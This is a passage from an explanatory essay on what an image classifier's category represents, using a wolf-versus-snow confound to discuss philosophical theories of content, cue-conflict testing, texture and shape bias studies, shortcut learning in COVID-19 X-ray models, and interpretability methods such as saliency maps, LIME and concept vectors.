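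A network that predicted what would happen next in video of the pasture would fit the theory better. If its category responded only to snow, it would predict the same behaviour for dogs and wolves in winter. A dog that ran to the farmer's whistle would then give the network evidence of a mistake without anyone supplying a label.

Such a learner also needs surroundings in which wolves and snow sometimes appear separately. Buckner cites William James, who doubted that we would distinguish coldness from wetness if the two always occurred together. In the kind of network Buckner discusses, a narrow middle layer has too few units to represent every pattern separately, so training tends to merge patterns that predict the same outcomes. In a world where wolves and snow always appeared together, the network would probably merge them too. Complete confounding that is limited to the early training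 data does less harm, because later experience can correct it.

The theory suggests a distinctive test: whether a learner adopts new cues for the same thing. Buckner describes an experiment on whether ravens represent what other ravens can see or only where they are looking. The birds first learned to spy on an experimenter's hidden food through a peephole. Later, they hid their own food while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven next door. They guarded the food as if a rival were watching, although they could see no rival and so had no gaze to follow. This is only one experiment, and some sceptics remain unconvinced, but a similar study of chimpanzees had a similar result. Likewise, a system whose category is about wolves should start to use howls or tracks once it can learn that these go with wolves.

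A drawback of the theory that matters for software is that two identical copies of a learning network could differ in content today because different environments would correct them differently next month. Buckner would probably accept this, since he makes content depend on how a system would most likely be revised in a given environment.

### Whether there is a further fact

Perhaps there is no correct answer, because there is nothing more to find out. Heemskerk reconstructs an argument for this by the philosopher Frances Egan. She holds that a theory of a cognitive ability is complete once it specifies the mathematical function that the system computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and what the internal states correlate with under normal conditions. According to Egan, this explains both success and occasional failure, and content is a "gloss" that scientists add to make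 the theory easier to understand. On this view, a neuroscientist could describe certain cells as representing faces, face-like shapes or two dots above a curved line, and chooses faces because readers care about faces.

The wolf classifier computes a function that turns 120,000 numbers into two probabilities. Its weights specify how, and the counts from the pasture give the correlations. Together, these facts explain why the alarm failed in summer, when there were wolves but no snow. An engineer can tell the farmer that the network mistook a dog for a wolf, and tell a colleague that it responded to snow. On Egan's view, these descriptions are compatible because each suits its purpose.

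Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be explanatory. Scientists must use the content to distinguish one internal state from another, and something other than their communicative purposes must determine it. He argues that content meets both conditions in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. The study described each face by 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin colour. Two types of cell compute the same function of these numbers, a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One type responds mainly to shape and the other mainly to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that the researchers distinguish the cells by their content, since both types compute the same function.

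A deflationist can object that the cells multiply by different lists of numbers, so they do not compute quite the same function. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains the values in a list, and that only the cell's response to shape or appearance does. But Egan's complete theory already includes correlations of this kind, so Heemskerk's argument depends more on his requirement that later parts of the brain can decode the information. If they can, a change in content would alter how, or how well, the animal recognises faces. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from 200 cells, but Heemskerk acknowledges that whether the brain does the same still needs to be tested.

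This is a reasonable defence of content in brains, where one state affects many later processes. In the wolf classifier, the category leads only to a label, and saying that it represents wolves, but wrongly, adds little to the explanation of the false alarms. It adds a standard by which they are false, but the engineers' purpose can also supply that standard. Deflation is therefore easier to defend for this classifier than for a monkey. Heemskerk asks only that content be as determinate as other things that scientists test for. That much determinacy might be enough to distinguish "muzzle" from "bright ground" but not "wolf" from "looks like a wolf".

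Cappelen and Dever consider a related view, on which people should treat a classifier's output as evidence and ignore the question of its content. Treated like a thermometer reading, the wolf alarm on this pasture would make snow certain and double the probability of a wolf. They object that this view assumes the output is reliable. Training on pictures of stop signs shows only that a network detects some property, perhaps one too complicated for people to grasp, that most of the positive examples have and most of the negative ones lack. That property may not accompany stop signs elsewhere, and alterations too small for people to notice can change the output completely. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a theory of when the evidence is reliable would be close to a theory of content. Their objection is serious for a network that nobody has tested under the conditions of its use, but on the pasture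 the counts show how reliable the alarm is, whatever its category represents.

### The verdicts compared

The first four rows of the table below are the accounts based on training history.

| What fixes the content | Complete confounding (data set A) | Partial confounding (data set B) | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict indication in training | Open | Wolves, if the network sorts every photograph correctly | Activations on the training photographs |
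| Weak indication in training | Open | Wolves correlate better with the label, but snow still qualifies | The strength of each correlation in training |
| Conditions for success in training | Open, unless the labellers' habits count | Wolves or their local signs | Losses on the conflict cases; how people chose the labels |
| Causes that training selected for a response to | Probably snow or brightness | Possibly still mostly snow | Tests of saved copies on new pictures |
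| Information in current surroundings | Whatever the activation goes with there; snow on the pasture | Depends on what the network learned | Counts of activations where people use the network |
| Success of those who use the output | Wolves at the farm, snow at the ski resort, open if nobody uses it | The same | What people do with the output, and when it works |
| Property shared by the cases with one label | Open | Wolves, if all the labels are right | The photographs and their labels |
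| Property the coders intended to mark | Wolves | Wolves | Instructions to the coders and their own accounts |
| Later correction, extended to this classifier | None of this kind while the weights are fixed; after further training, whatever the corrections favour | The same | Changes after errors, and the use of new cues |
| Purposes of the explanation | No further fact | No further fact | None for content; tests still show what the network responds to |

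## Testing with images on which the candidates disagree

The engineers can find out which of the four rules a classifier follows by showing it photographs on which the rules give different answers. Data set A contains no wolves on grass and no dogs in snow, so they need new photographs. Suppose they train another network on data set A, gather 100 new photographs of each combination of animal and ground, and count how often the network answers "wolf".

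| | In snow | On grass | Effect of snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 98% | 40% | 58 points |
| Dogs | 70% | 2% | 68 points |
| Effect of the animal | 28 points | 38 points | |

Replacing a dog with a wolf raises the share of "wolf" answers by 28 points in snow and 38 points on grass, an average of 33. Replacing grass with snow raises it by 58 points for wolves and 68 for dogs, an average of 63. The interaction is −10 points, whether calculated as the animal's effect in snow minus its effect on grass (28 − 38) or as the effect of snow for wolves minus its effect for dogs (58 − 68).

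Each candidate predicts a different pattern. The last column below gives the share of the network's 400 answers that agree with the rule.

| Candidate | Effect of the animal | Effect of snow | Interaction | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Snow | 0 | 100 | 0 | 81.5% |
| Wolf and snow | 50 | 50 | +100 | 71.5% |
| Wolf or snow | 50 | 50 | −100 | 76.5% |
| The network | 33 | 63 | −10 | |

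The network follows none of these rules exactly. "Wolf" fits worst, because the network accepts most of the dogs in snow and rejects most of the wolves on grass. "Snow" fits best, but a pure snow detector would accept wolves and dogs on grass equally often, and this network accepts 40 of the wolves and only 2 of the dogs. The two compound rules predict the same average effects and differ only in the interaction they predict. The measured interaction, −10, is far from both predictions.

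The network is better described as adding up evidence from the animal and the ground, with more weight on the ground. This is clearer in the odds of a "wolf" answer than in the percentages. On grass, the odds are 2 to 98 for a dog and 40 to 60 for a wolf, which is about 33 times higher. Replacing grass with snow multiplies the odds for a dog by about 114. If these two effects multiply, the network should label 98.7 percent of the wolves in snow "wolf", and it labeled 98 percent of them that way. So the interaction of −10 points probably reflects the percentage scale, which leaves little room for an effect near 100, rather than a special response to the combination. The interaction could also be chance, because with 100 photographs in each cell its standard error is about 7 points, compared with about 3.5 for each average effect.

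The new photographs may have a confound of their own. If the wolves on grass were mostly on frosty grass and the dogs on summer lawns, a network that responds only to whiteness might accept 40 percent of the wolves and 2 percent of the dogs. The engineers would then wrongly conclude that the network recognizes wolves to some extent. They should at least check whether the ground differs between the 40 wolves it accepted and the 60 it rejected.

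*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, on all four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. CLIP classified 88.3 percent of water birds correctly on water and 70.1 percent on land. For land birds, it was right 99.1 percent of the time on land and 90.5 percent on water. Changing the bird from a land bird to a water bird raised the share of "water bird" answers by an average of 74 points, while changing the background from land to water raised it by 13. CLIP was therefore responding mainly to the bird, although it was less accurate for both kinds of bird when the background didn't match.

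### Where the images come from

The simplest source of test images is more photographs. CounterAnimal contains unedited pictures of 45 kinds of animal from the wildlife application iNaturalist, divided into typical and atypical surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 123 Arctic foxes and 87 prairie chickens in snow, and 238 Arctic foxes and 259 prairie chickens in green surroundings. These two animals would supply all four combinations of animal and background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the collection much as our engineers would. Its training pictures show each animal on only one background, such as one class always in snow and the other on grass, and its test pictures include the reverse pairings.

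Real photographs avoid editing marks, but other things change along with the background. An Arctic fox is usually white in winter and brown in summer, so a network that fails on foxes in green surroundings may be failing partly because the coat is no longer white. The background categories are also broad. *SwordBench* groups plain white backgrounds with snow, and shrubs and trees with grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes CounterAnimal as designed to challenge even CLIP models, so failure rates on it may be higher than on a random sample of animals in unusual places.

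Compositing, which means cutting an animal out of one picture and pasting it into another, lets the engineers put exactly the same wolf on 50 different backgrounds. But the pasting may itself cause the network to make errors, and a wolf cut from a snowy photograph can bring a white fringe with it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) controls for this by pasting some objects onto a different background from the same class and others onto a background from a random class. Both kinds of picture have been cut and pasted, so the difference in accuracy between them is better evidence about the background than a comparison with the original photographs would be. For the wolves, the equivalent is to paste some of them onto new pictures of snow.

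Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch between object and background. They prepared 1,137 backgrounds by removing the original object and filling in the gap, and pasted in objects from up to 918 classes. They used ten trained classifiers to measure how far each new object was from the original one. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar lists, so they defined the distance between two classes as the average difference between their lists. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant ones. The decline remained when they controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular object and background. It also remained when they controlled for visible seams on a separate set of 30,000 composites.

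The size of the effect varied with the background. On most backgrounds, accuracy fell as the object became more foreign to the scene, but on a minority, more often scenes with buildings or household things, it rose. A test with one snowy hillside and one lawn could therefore give an unrepresentative result. The curve also changed shape when Bersch and colleagues measured distance using a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings.

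They also tested the object and the background separately. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs. With the object removed, six representative models still classified it correctly 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These models mostly use the object, but the background also gives them evidence of its class.

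Image generators can blend an animal into a new scene with matching light and shadows. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* describes such pictures as more realistic than cut-and-paste ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places each of 33 classes, including polar bears and prairie chickens, in the same range of generated settings, such as snow, forest, desert, water and indoor scenes. However, the generator may also alter the animal. Because most of the animals on lawns in its training images were dogs, a generator asked to put a wolf on a lawn may give it a shorter muzzle and floppier ears, which would make the answer "dog" partly correct.

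Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare each picture with a matched copy from which they have removed one cue. They measure the cue's effect as

Δ = z(original) − z(cue removed)

where z is the network's score for its original answer, before the final step turns scores into probabilities. They discard a pair if the removal fails, changes much else in the picture or leaves conspicuous marks. They also discard it if Δ is below a threshold, because they want to study cues that matter to the network. Engineers who want to know how often the network uses snow should not apply that last filter, since it would leave them only with pictures on which the answer is yes.

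### Texture or shape?

The best-known test with conflicting images concerns two properties of the object itself, its shape and its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks recognise a cat by its shape or by its fur. They first tried removing one of the two. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on line drawings of edges. This was weak evidence that they relied on texture, because the images looked so unlike the photographs the networks had learned from that a network might fail on them even if it normally used shape.

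So they made pictures in which shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. This produced 1,280 conflict images. There were 16 possible classes, and all four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

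When people named one of the two classes in the picture, their answer matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The networks' answers mostly matched the texture. Shape accounted for 42.9 percent of such answers from AlexNet, 31.2 percent from GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent from ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent from VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all the ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures gave answers that matched the shape 81 percent of the time.

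Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images for several reasons. The borrowed textures still contain colours and bits of outline. They fill the background as well as the object, so a network has more texture than shape to respond to. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

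Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the whole object, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

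| | Whole shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost nearly three quarters of it when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

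However, the interventions differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 percent of the shape. A network that used both equally could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a property completely and that shuffling adds block-like edges. A shuffled picture of a wolf also looks very strange, which raises the same problem that Geirhos and colleagues had with silhouettes.

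Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these separate the 16 classes. Their measure of separation, J, is the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The damage done by an alteration is

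SDI = 1 − J(altered)/J(clean)

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25 if, for example, blurring reduces J from 2 to 1.5. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them along a grid to weaken shape, at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. This is evidence that the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

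The matched scale may not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping. At one representative pair of settings, before any matching, four of their five convolutional networks did worse after blurring than after warping. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64.1 percent of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3 percent after warping. Warping leaves patches of an object connected and may be easier for the networks to handle than shuffling. Blurring also softens outlines, so some of the drop in accuracy that Jiang and colleagues attribute to lost texture may come from lost shape. They limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and measurements they used.

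*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both the original conflict images and the way researchers score them. The study's 88 participants agreed poorly on which texture the images contained. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If nobody can recognise the texture in an image, a network that ignores it has not shown that it prefers shape.

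The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that names the shape in 8 percent of the images and the texture in 2 percent gets the same score as one that manages 80 and 20 percent, although the first rarely recognises either. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could give any of their usual answers, they named the shape in an average of 4 percent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 percent. When only the benchmark's own classes counted, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Shape's share of these answers therefore rose from 16 to 40 percent, with the same networks and images.

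Kim and colleagues propose a new set of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, supply the shapes, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, supply the textures. Each image's score is one divided by the rank of the correct class in the network's full list of answers, so a correct class ranked first scores 1 and one ranked fourth scores 0.25. Texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

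This shows that the network can use either property when it appears clearly and without a competing cue, but not which one the network uses for an ordinary photograph of a cat, where both are present. The classes were also chosen for having either a distinctive shape or a distinctive texture, whereas most animals have some of each.

Together, the three later studies make it hard to defend the general claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture, or towards shape. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that damage to either property disrupts older standard networks more easily than it disrupts people. This holds for all four alterations in Burgert and colleagues' data.

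### Winning a conflict and being relied on

Part of the dispute arises because researchers are measuring two different things. Some test which cue the classifier follows when the cues in an image conflict. Others measure how much its answer depends on each cue when the cues agree, as they do in most ordinary photographs.

Suppose a wolf classifier adds 2 to its score for a wolf and subtracts 2 for a dog, adds 3 for snow and subtracts 3 for grass, and answers "wolf" if the total is above zero. A wolf on grass scores 2 − 3 = −1 and a dog in snow scores −2 + 3 = 1, so the ground determines the answer whenever it conflicts with the animal. If engineers then take ordinary pictures of wolves in snow and dogs on grass and replace the ground with plain grey that adds nothing to the score, the wolves score 2 and the dogs −2, and every answer is still correct. Someone using the usual suppression test,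 which measures loss of accuracy, would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not rely on the ground.

The same network also classifies every image correctly if the engineers black out the animals and leave the ground. Either cue is enough by itself, so accuracy stays at 100 percent when one is removed, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network relies on neither. The score does change. For a wolf in snow, it is 5 with both cues, 2 without the snow and 3 without the wolf. This is a good reason to measure the change in score, as Wang and Lu do, and not only the number of wrong answers.

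A network that detects "wolf and snow" rejects wolves on grass, which suggests that it relies on the background, and rejects dogs in snow, which suggests that it relies on the animal. Across both kinds of conflict, neither cue dominates. But the network needs both cues, so removing either one from a picture of a wolf in snow changes its answer.

The right measurement depends on what the engineers want to know. If they are worried that the wolves will leave the snow and walk onto grass, the results on conflict images matter most, because those images match the situation in which the alarm will be used. If they want to know what drives the network's answers on pictures like those it was trained on, they should suppress each cue in those pictures, and then both together. Conflict images are still useful for that purpose, but one cue can outweigh the other in all of them by only a narrow margin,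 as the ground does here by 3 to 2.

### Detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (Allen School, 2021).

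The training data were a medical version of data set A. All the negative images came from the National Institutes of Health collection that Zech and colleagues had also used. The 408 positive images came from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from websites and the figures of scientific papers. Anything that distinguished the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues also built a second data set that should have been better, because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

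DeGrave and colleagues first tested the networks on images from outside hospitals. A network trained on the first data set did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. Performance also dropped sharply when a network was trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first data set. These drops alone do not prove that the networks used shortcuts. The published figures may have shown unusually obvious cases, while some of the Spanish patients may have had a positive laboratory test but clear lungs. However, the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. It also remained with simpler networks.

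Next they used attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image's edges, the diaphragm, the shoulders, and the small letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right. Such maps can suggest a candidate that nobody had listed, but a highlighted region may contain several cues, and the map does not show which one mattered.

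For the third test, DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative X-rays pass for positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of disease. They also added and removed the letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably switched their answers on the altered images, so the generators had changed enough of what the classifiers used. But because these features changed together, we can't tell from the switch how much each contributed. The generators also learned how the two collections differ, not how the classifiers work, so some of their changes may have had no effect on the output.

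So DeGrave and colleagues edited single features by hand. In one pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative, they swapped the letters marking left or right. The swap multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's by nearly 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700, and only four of 1,000 random patches raised them more.

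These edits are the most convincing part of the study because they change one thing and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere. But even a millionfold rise in the odds may not alter the diagnosis, since it can take a prediction from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The figures are also for individual images, so they show that the letters can strongly affect these networks, but not how often the letters determine the diagnosis.

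The first test would also miss any shortcut that still works at the outside hospital, like the chest tubes in Zech and colleagues' example. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body, about as reliably in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut. The position of the shoulders also differed between positive and negative images in both data sets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts like these, but they did not measure the share directly.

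A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for confounds in the data rather than in a finished classifier. It trained networks to predict the diagnosis from differences in sharpness or contrast alone. They succeeded on COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not on three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the source of the positive Spanish images, so even a well-curated collection can become part of a confounded data set if researchers take their negative cases from elsewhere.

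### Candidates that no image separates

Every test described here needs a picture that fits one candidate but not the other, and someone who can tell which one it fits. For some pairs of candidates, no such picture exists. The wolf network receives only the 120,000 numbers that make up a photograph. If a dog looks exactly like a wolf from the camera's position, photographs of the two consist of the same numbers, and the network must classify them the same way. Testing with photographs therefore cannot settle Ryder's question of whether the category represents wolves or only their outward signs.

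In other cases the picture exists, but nobody can say whether a candidate applies to it. Wolves and dogs can interbreed, and experts may disagree about whether a particular hybrid counts as a wolf. If the network answers "wolf", that is evidence about what its category includes, but it cannot count for or against the candidate "wolf" until someone decides whether that candidate includes the hybrid. The same problem arises with a blurred shape at the edge of a forest, and with slush, which may or may not count as snow.

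People could test other candidates but would not think of them. A network may respond to a faint pattern that a certain make of camera leaves in its pictures, or to some combination of fur and shadow that has no name. In either case, the engineers' four cells would show only that something other than snow affects the answer. More pictures help, but there are about 10 to the power of 289,000 possible pictures if each of the 120,000 numbers can take 256 values, so two different rules can agree on all the photographs anyone will ever take.

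Even clear test results can show which inputs a network accepts and what it bases its decisions on, yet leave open the content of its category. Two networks could produce the same four percentages in different ways. One could have separate states for the animal and the ground and combine them at the end, while the other has a single state that mixes them from the start. Only the first would have a state that could represent a wolf apart from its surroundings.

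## Reading the internal states

To find out whether a network has separate states for the animal and the ground, the engineers have to examine what happens between the pixels and the answer. Several methods do this without altering the network, but they all need pictures. If those pictures come from data set A, the confound can spoil each method in a different way.

### Which pixels mattered

An attribution map gives every pixel in a photograph a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest version measures how much the "wolf" score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A popular refinement, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline picture, such as plain black, and fades in the photograph in small steps. It averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over these steps, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph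 and the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects how snow appears in the map. If the baseline is white, the difference is zero wherever the snow is pure white, so the map will be blank there even if the network relies only on the snow.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that uses only the classifier's outputs. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the probability of "wolf" for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount in this sum, and the patches that add the most form the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this cannot explain a classifier that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the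 tone does not belong to any one patch. The same problem would arise with a wolf network that responded to the bluish light of a winter scene.

In their best-known experiment, they trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, or just a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, and answered again.

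| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. The classifier's two errors were conflict cases, and 12 students had worked out the answer from the ten pictures alone. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so we don't know how many more students would have noticed the snow on a second look. All the students judged the same bad classifier, so the experiment could not show whether the explanations would also have made them distrust a good one.

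### Maps that would look the same for an untrained network

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

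Maps made from plain gradients changed in both tests, as did those from Grad-CAM, which computes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers the experimenters randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers.

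Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. This comparison is worrying for the wolf network because a wolf has many more edges than a field of snow, so a map that mostly traces edges will outline the wolf. The engineers would conclude that the network was responding to the animal, but they would have drawn the same conclusion about a network with random weights.

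*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, found that the results of such tests depend on the task. It used pictures that contained more than one object and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of an untrained network. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed. So a method that fails the original tests may still be useful when the candidates occupy different parts of the picture, as wolves and snow do. But the experimenters already knew which object determined the label, which is what the engineers are trying to find out with data set A.

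### Confounds that nobody is looking for

In practice, engineers may not have thought of a confounder such as snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with known faults to test whether explanations would reveal them. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. For each task, the researchers added a signal to the training pictures of one class: a printed hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to pictures it had assigned to other classes switched its answer to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

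They then compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights the signal and nothing else. On their similarity scale, values from 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate and values above 0.75 are high. These are the scores of plain slope maps for pictures that contained the tag:

| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
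| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as much when the network ignores it as when the network relies on it. For the dogs, the maps suggest reliance on the tag more strongly for the network that ignores it than for the faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and highlighted snow may be no stronger. When the signal was a background blur, the maps did not reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew about it.

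Someone who doesn't know about the hospital tag might look only at pictures without one. On such pictures, the maps of faulty and sound networks differed, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which counts as weak. But engineers with only one network have nothing to compare its maps with, and even if they did, they couldn't tell from a difference that a hospital tag had caused it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In half of the conditions, they warned participants about possible confounds. People who saw only the predictions of a faulty classifier gave it a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Attribution maps lowered the median to 3 in both groups. Only people who were warned and saw explanations based on named concepts rejected the faulty classifier, giving it a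 median rating of 2.

This result is much less encouraging than the husky one, but the two experiments differ in more than the type of explanation. The graduate students in the husky experiment had seen two errors that directly suggested the classifier was using the snow. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and argues that, when researchers evaluate all types of explanation on the same measure, some may detect confounds unknown to the user.

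### Tracing a decision to the training pictures

Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a wolf on grass as a dog. The absence of snow may have caused the error, but a saliency map of the photograph can't highlight missing snow. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) addresses this by drawing the map on the training images instead.

One method first finds the training pictures that influenced the decision. For a training picture and a test picture, it calculates the direction in which each one's loss would push the weights, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is positive, a little more training on the first picture would reduce the loss on the second, and if it is negative, the loss would grow. The method then calculates how much the cosine would change if each pixel of the training picture changed slightly,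 which gives a map of the regions that made the training picture helpful or harmful.

In one test, researchers trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. Their new method picked out training pictures of sheep with red squares, and its maps highlighted the squares.

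In another check, Bacha and George kept only the most influential pixels of a training picture, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network for one more step. With the top 20 percent of pixels, the loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, while with a random 20 percent it rose by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when 70 percent of pixels were kept. So the maps locate pixels that matter in training, at least for a small network and small pictures.

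For the wolf network, such a map could draw attention to the snow even if no one had suspected it. Making the map requires the training pictures, which engineers who download a network usually don't have. Like other attribution maps, it also shows only a region, so if the ground is highlighted, the network could be responding to snow, brightness or smoothness.

### Concept vectors

Saliency maps highlight pixels, but the category's possible referents are properties such as "wolf" and "snow". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that tests for such properties directly. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A program records one layer's activations for every picture and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular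 to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's examples.

The next step measures whether the output responds to that direction. If f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, h is the score that the later layers compute for a class, and v is the concept vector with length 1, then the sensitivity is

S(x) = lim (h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)))/ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

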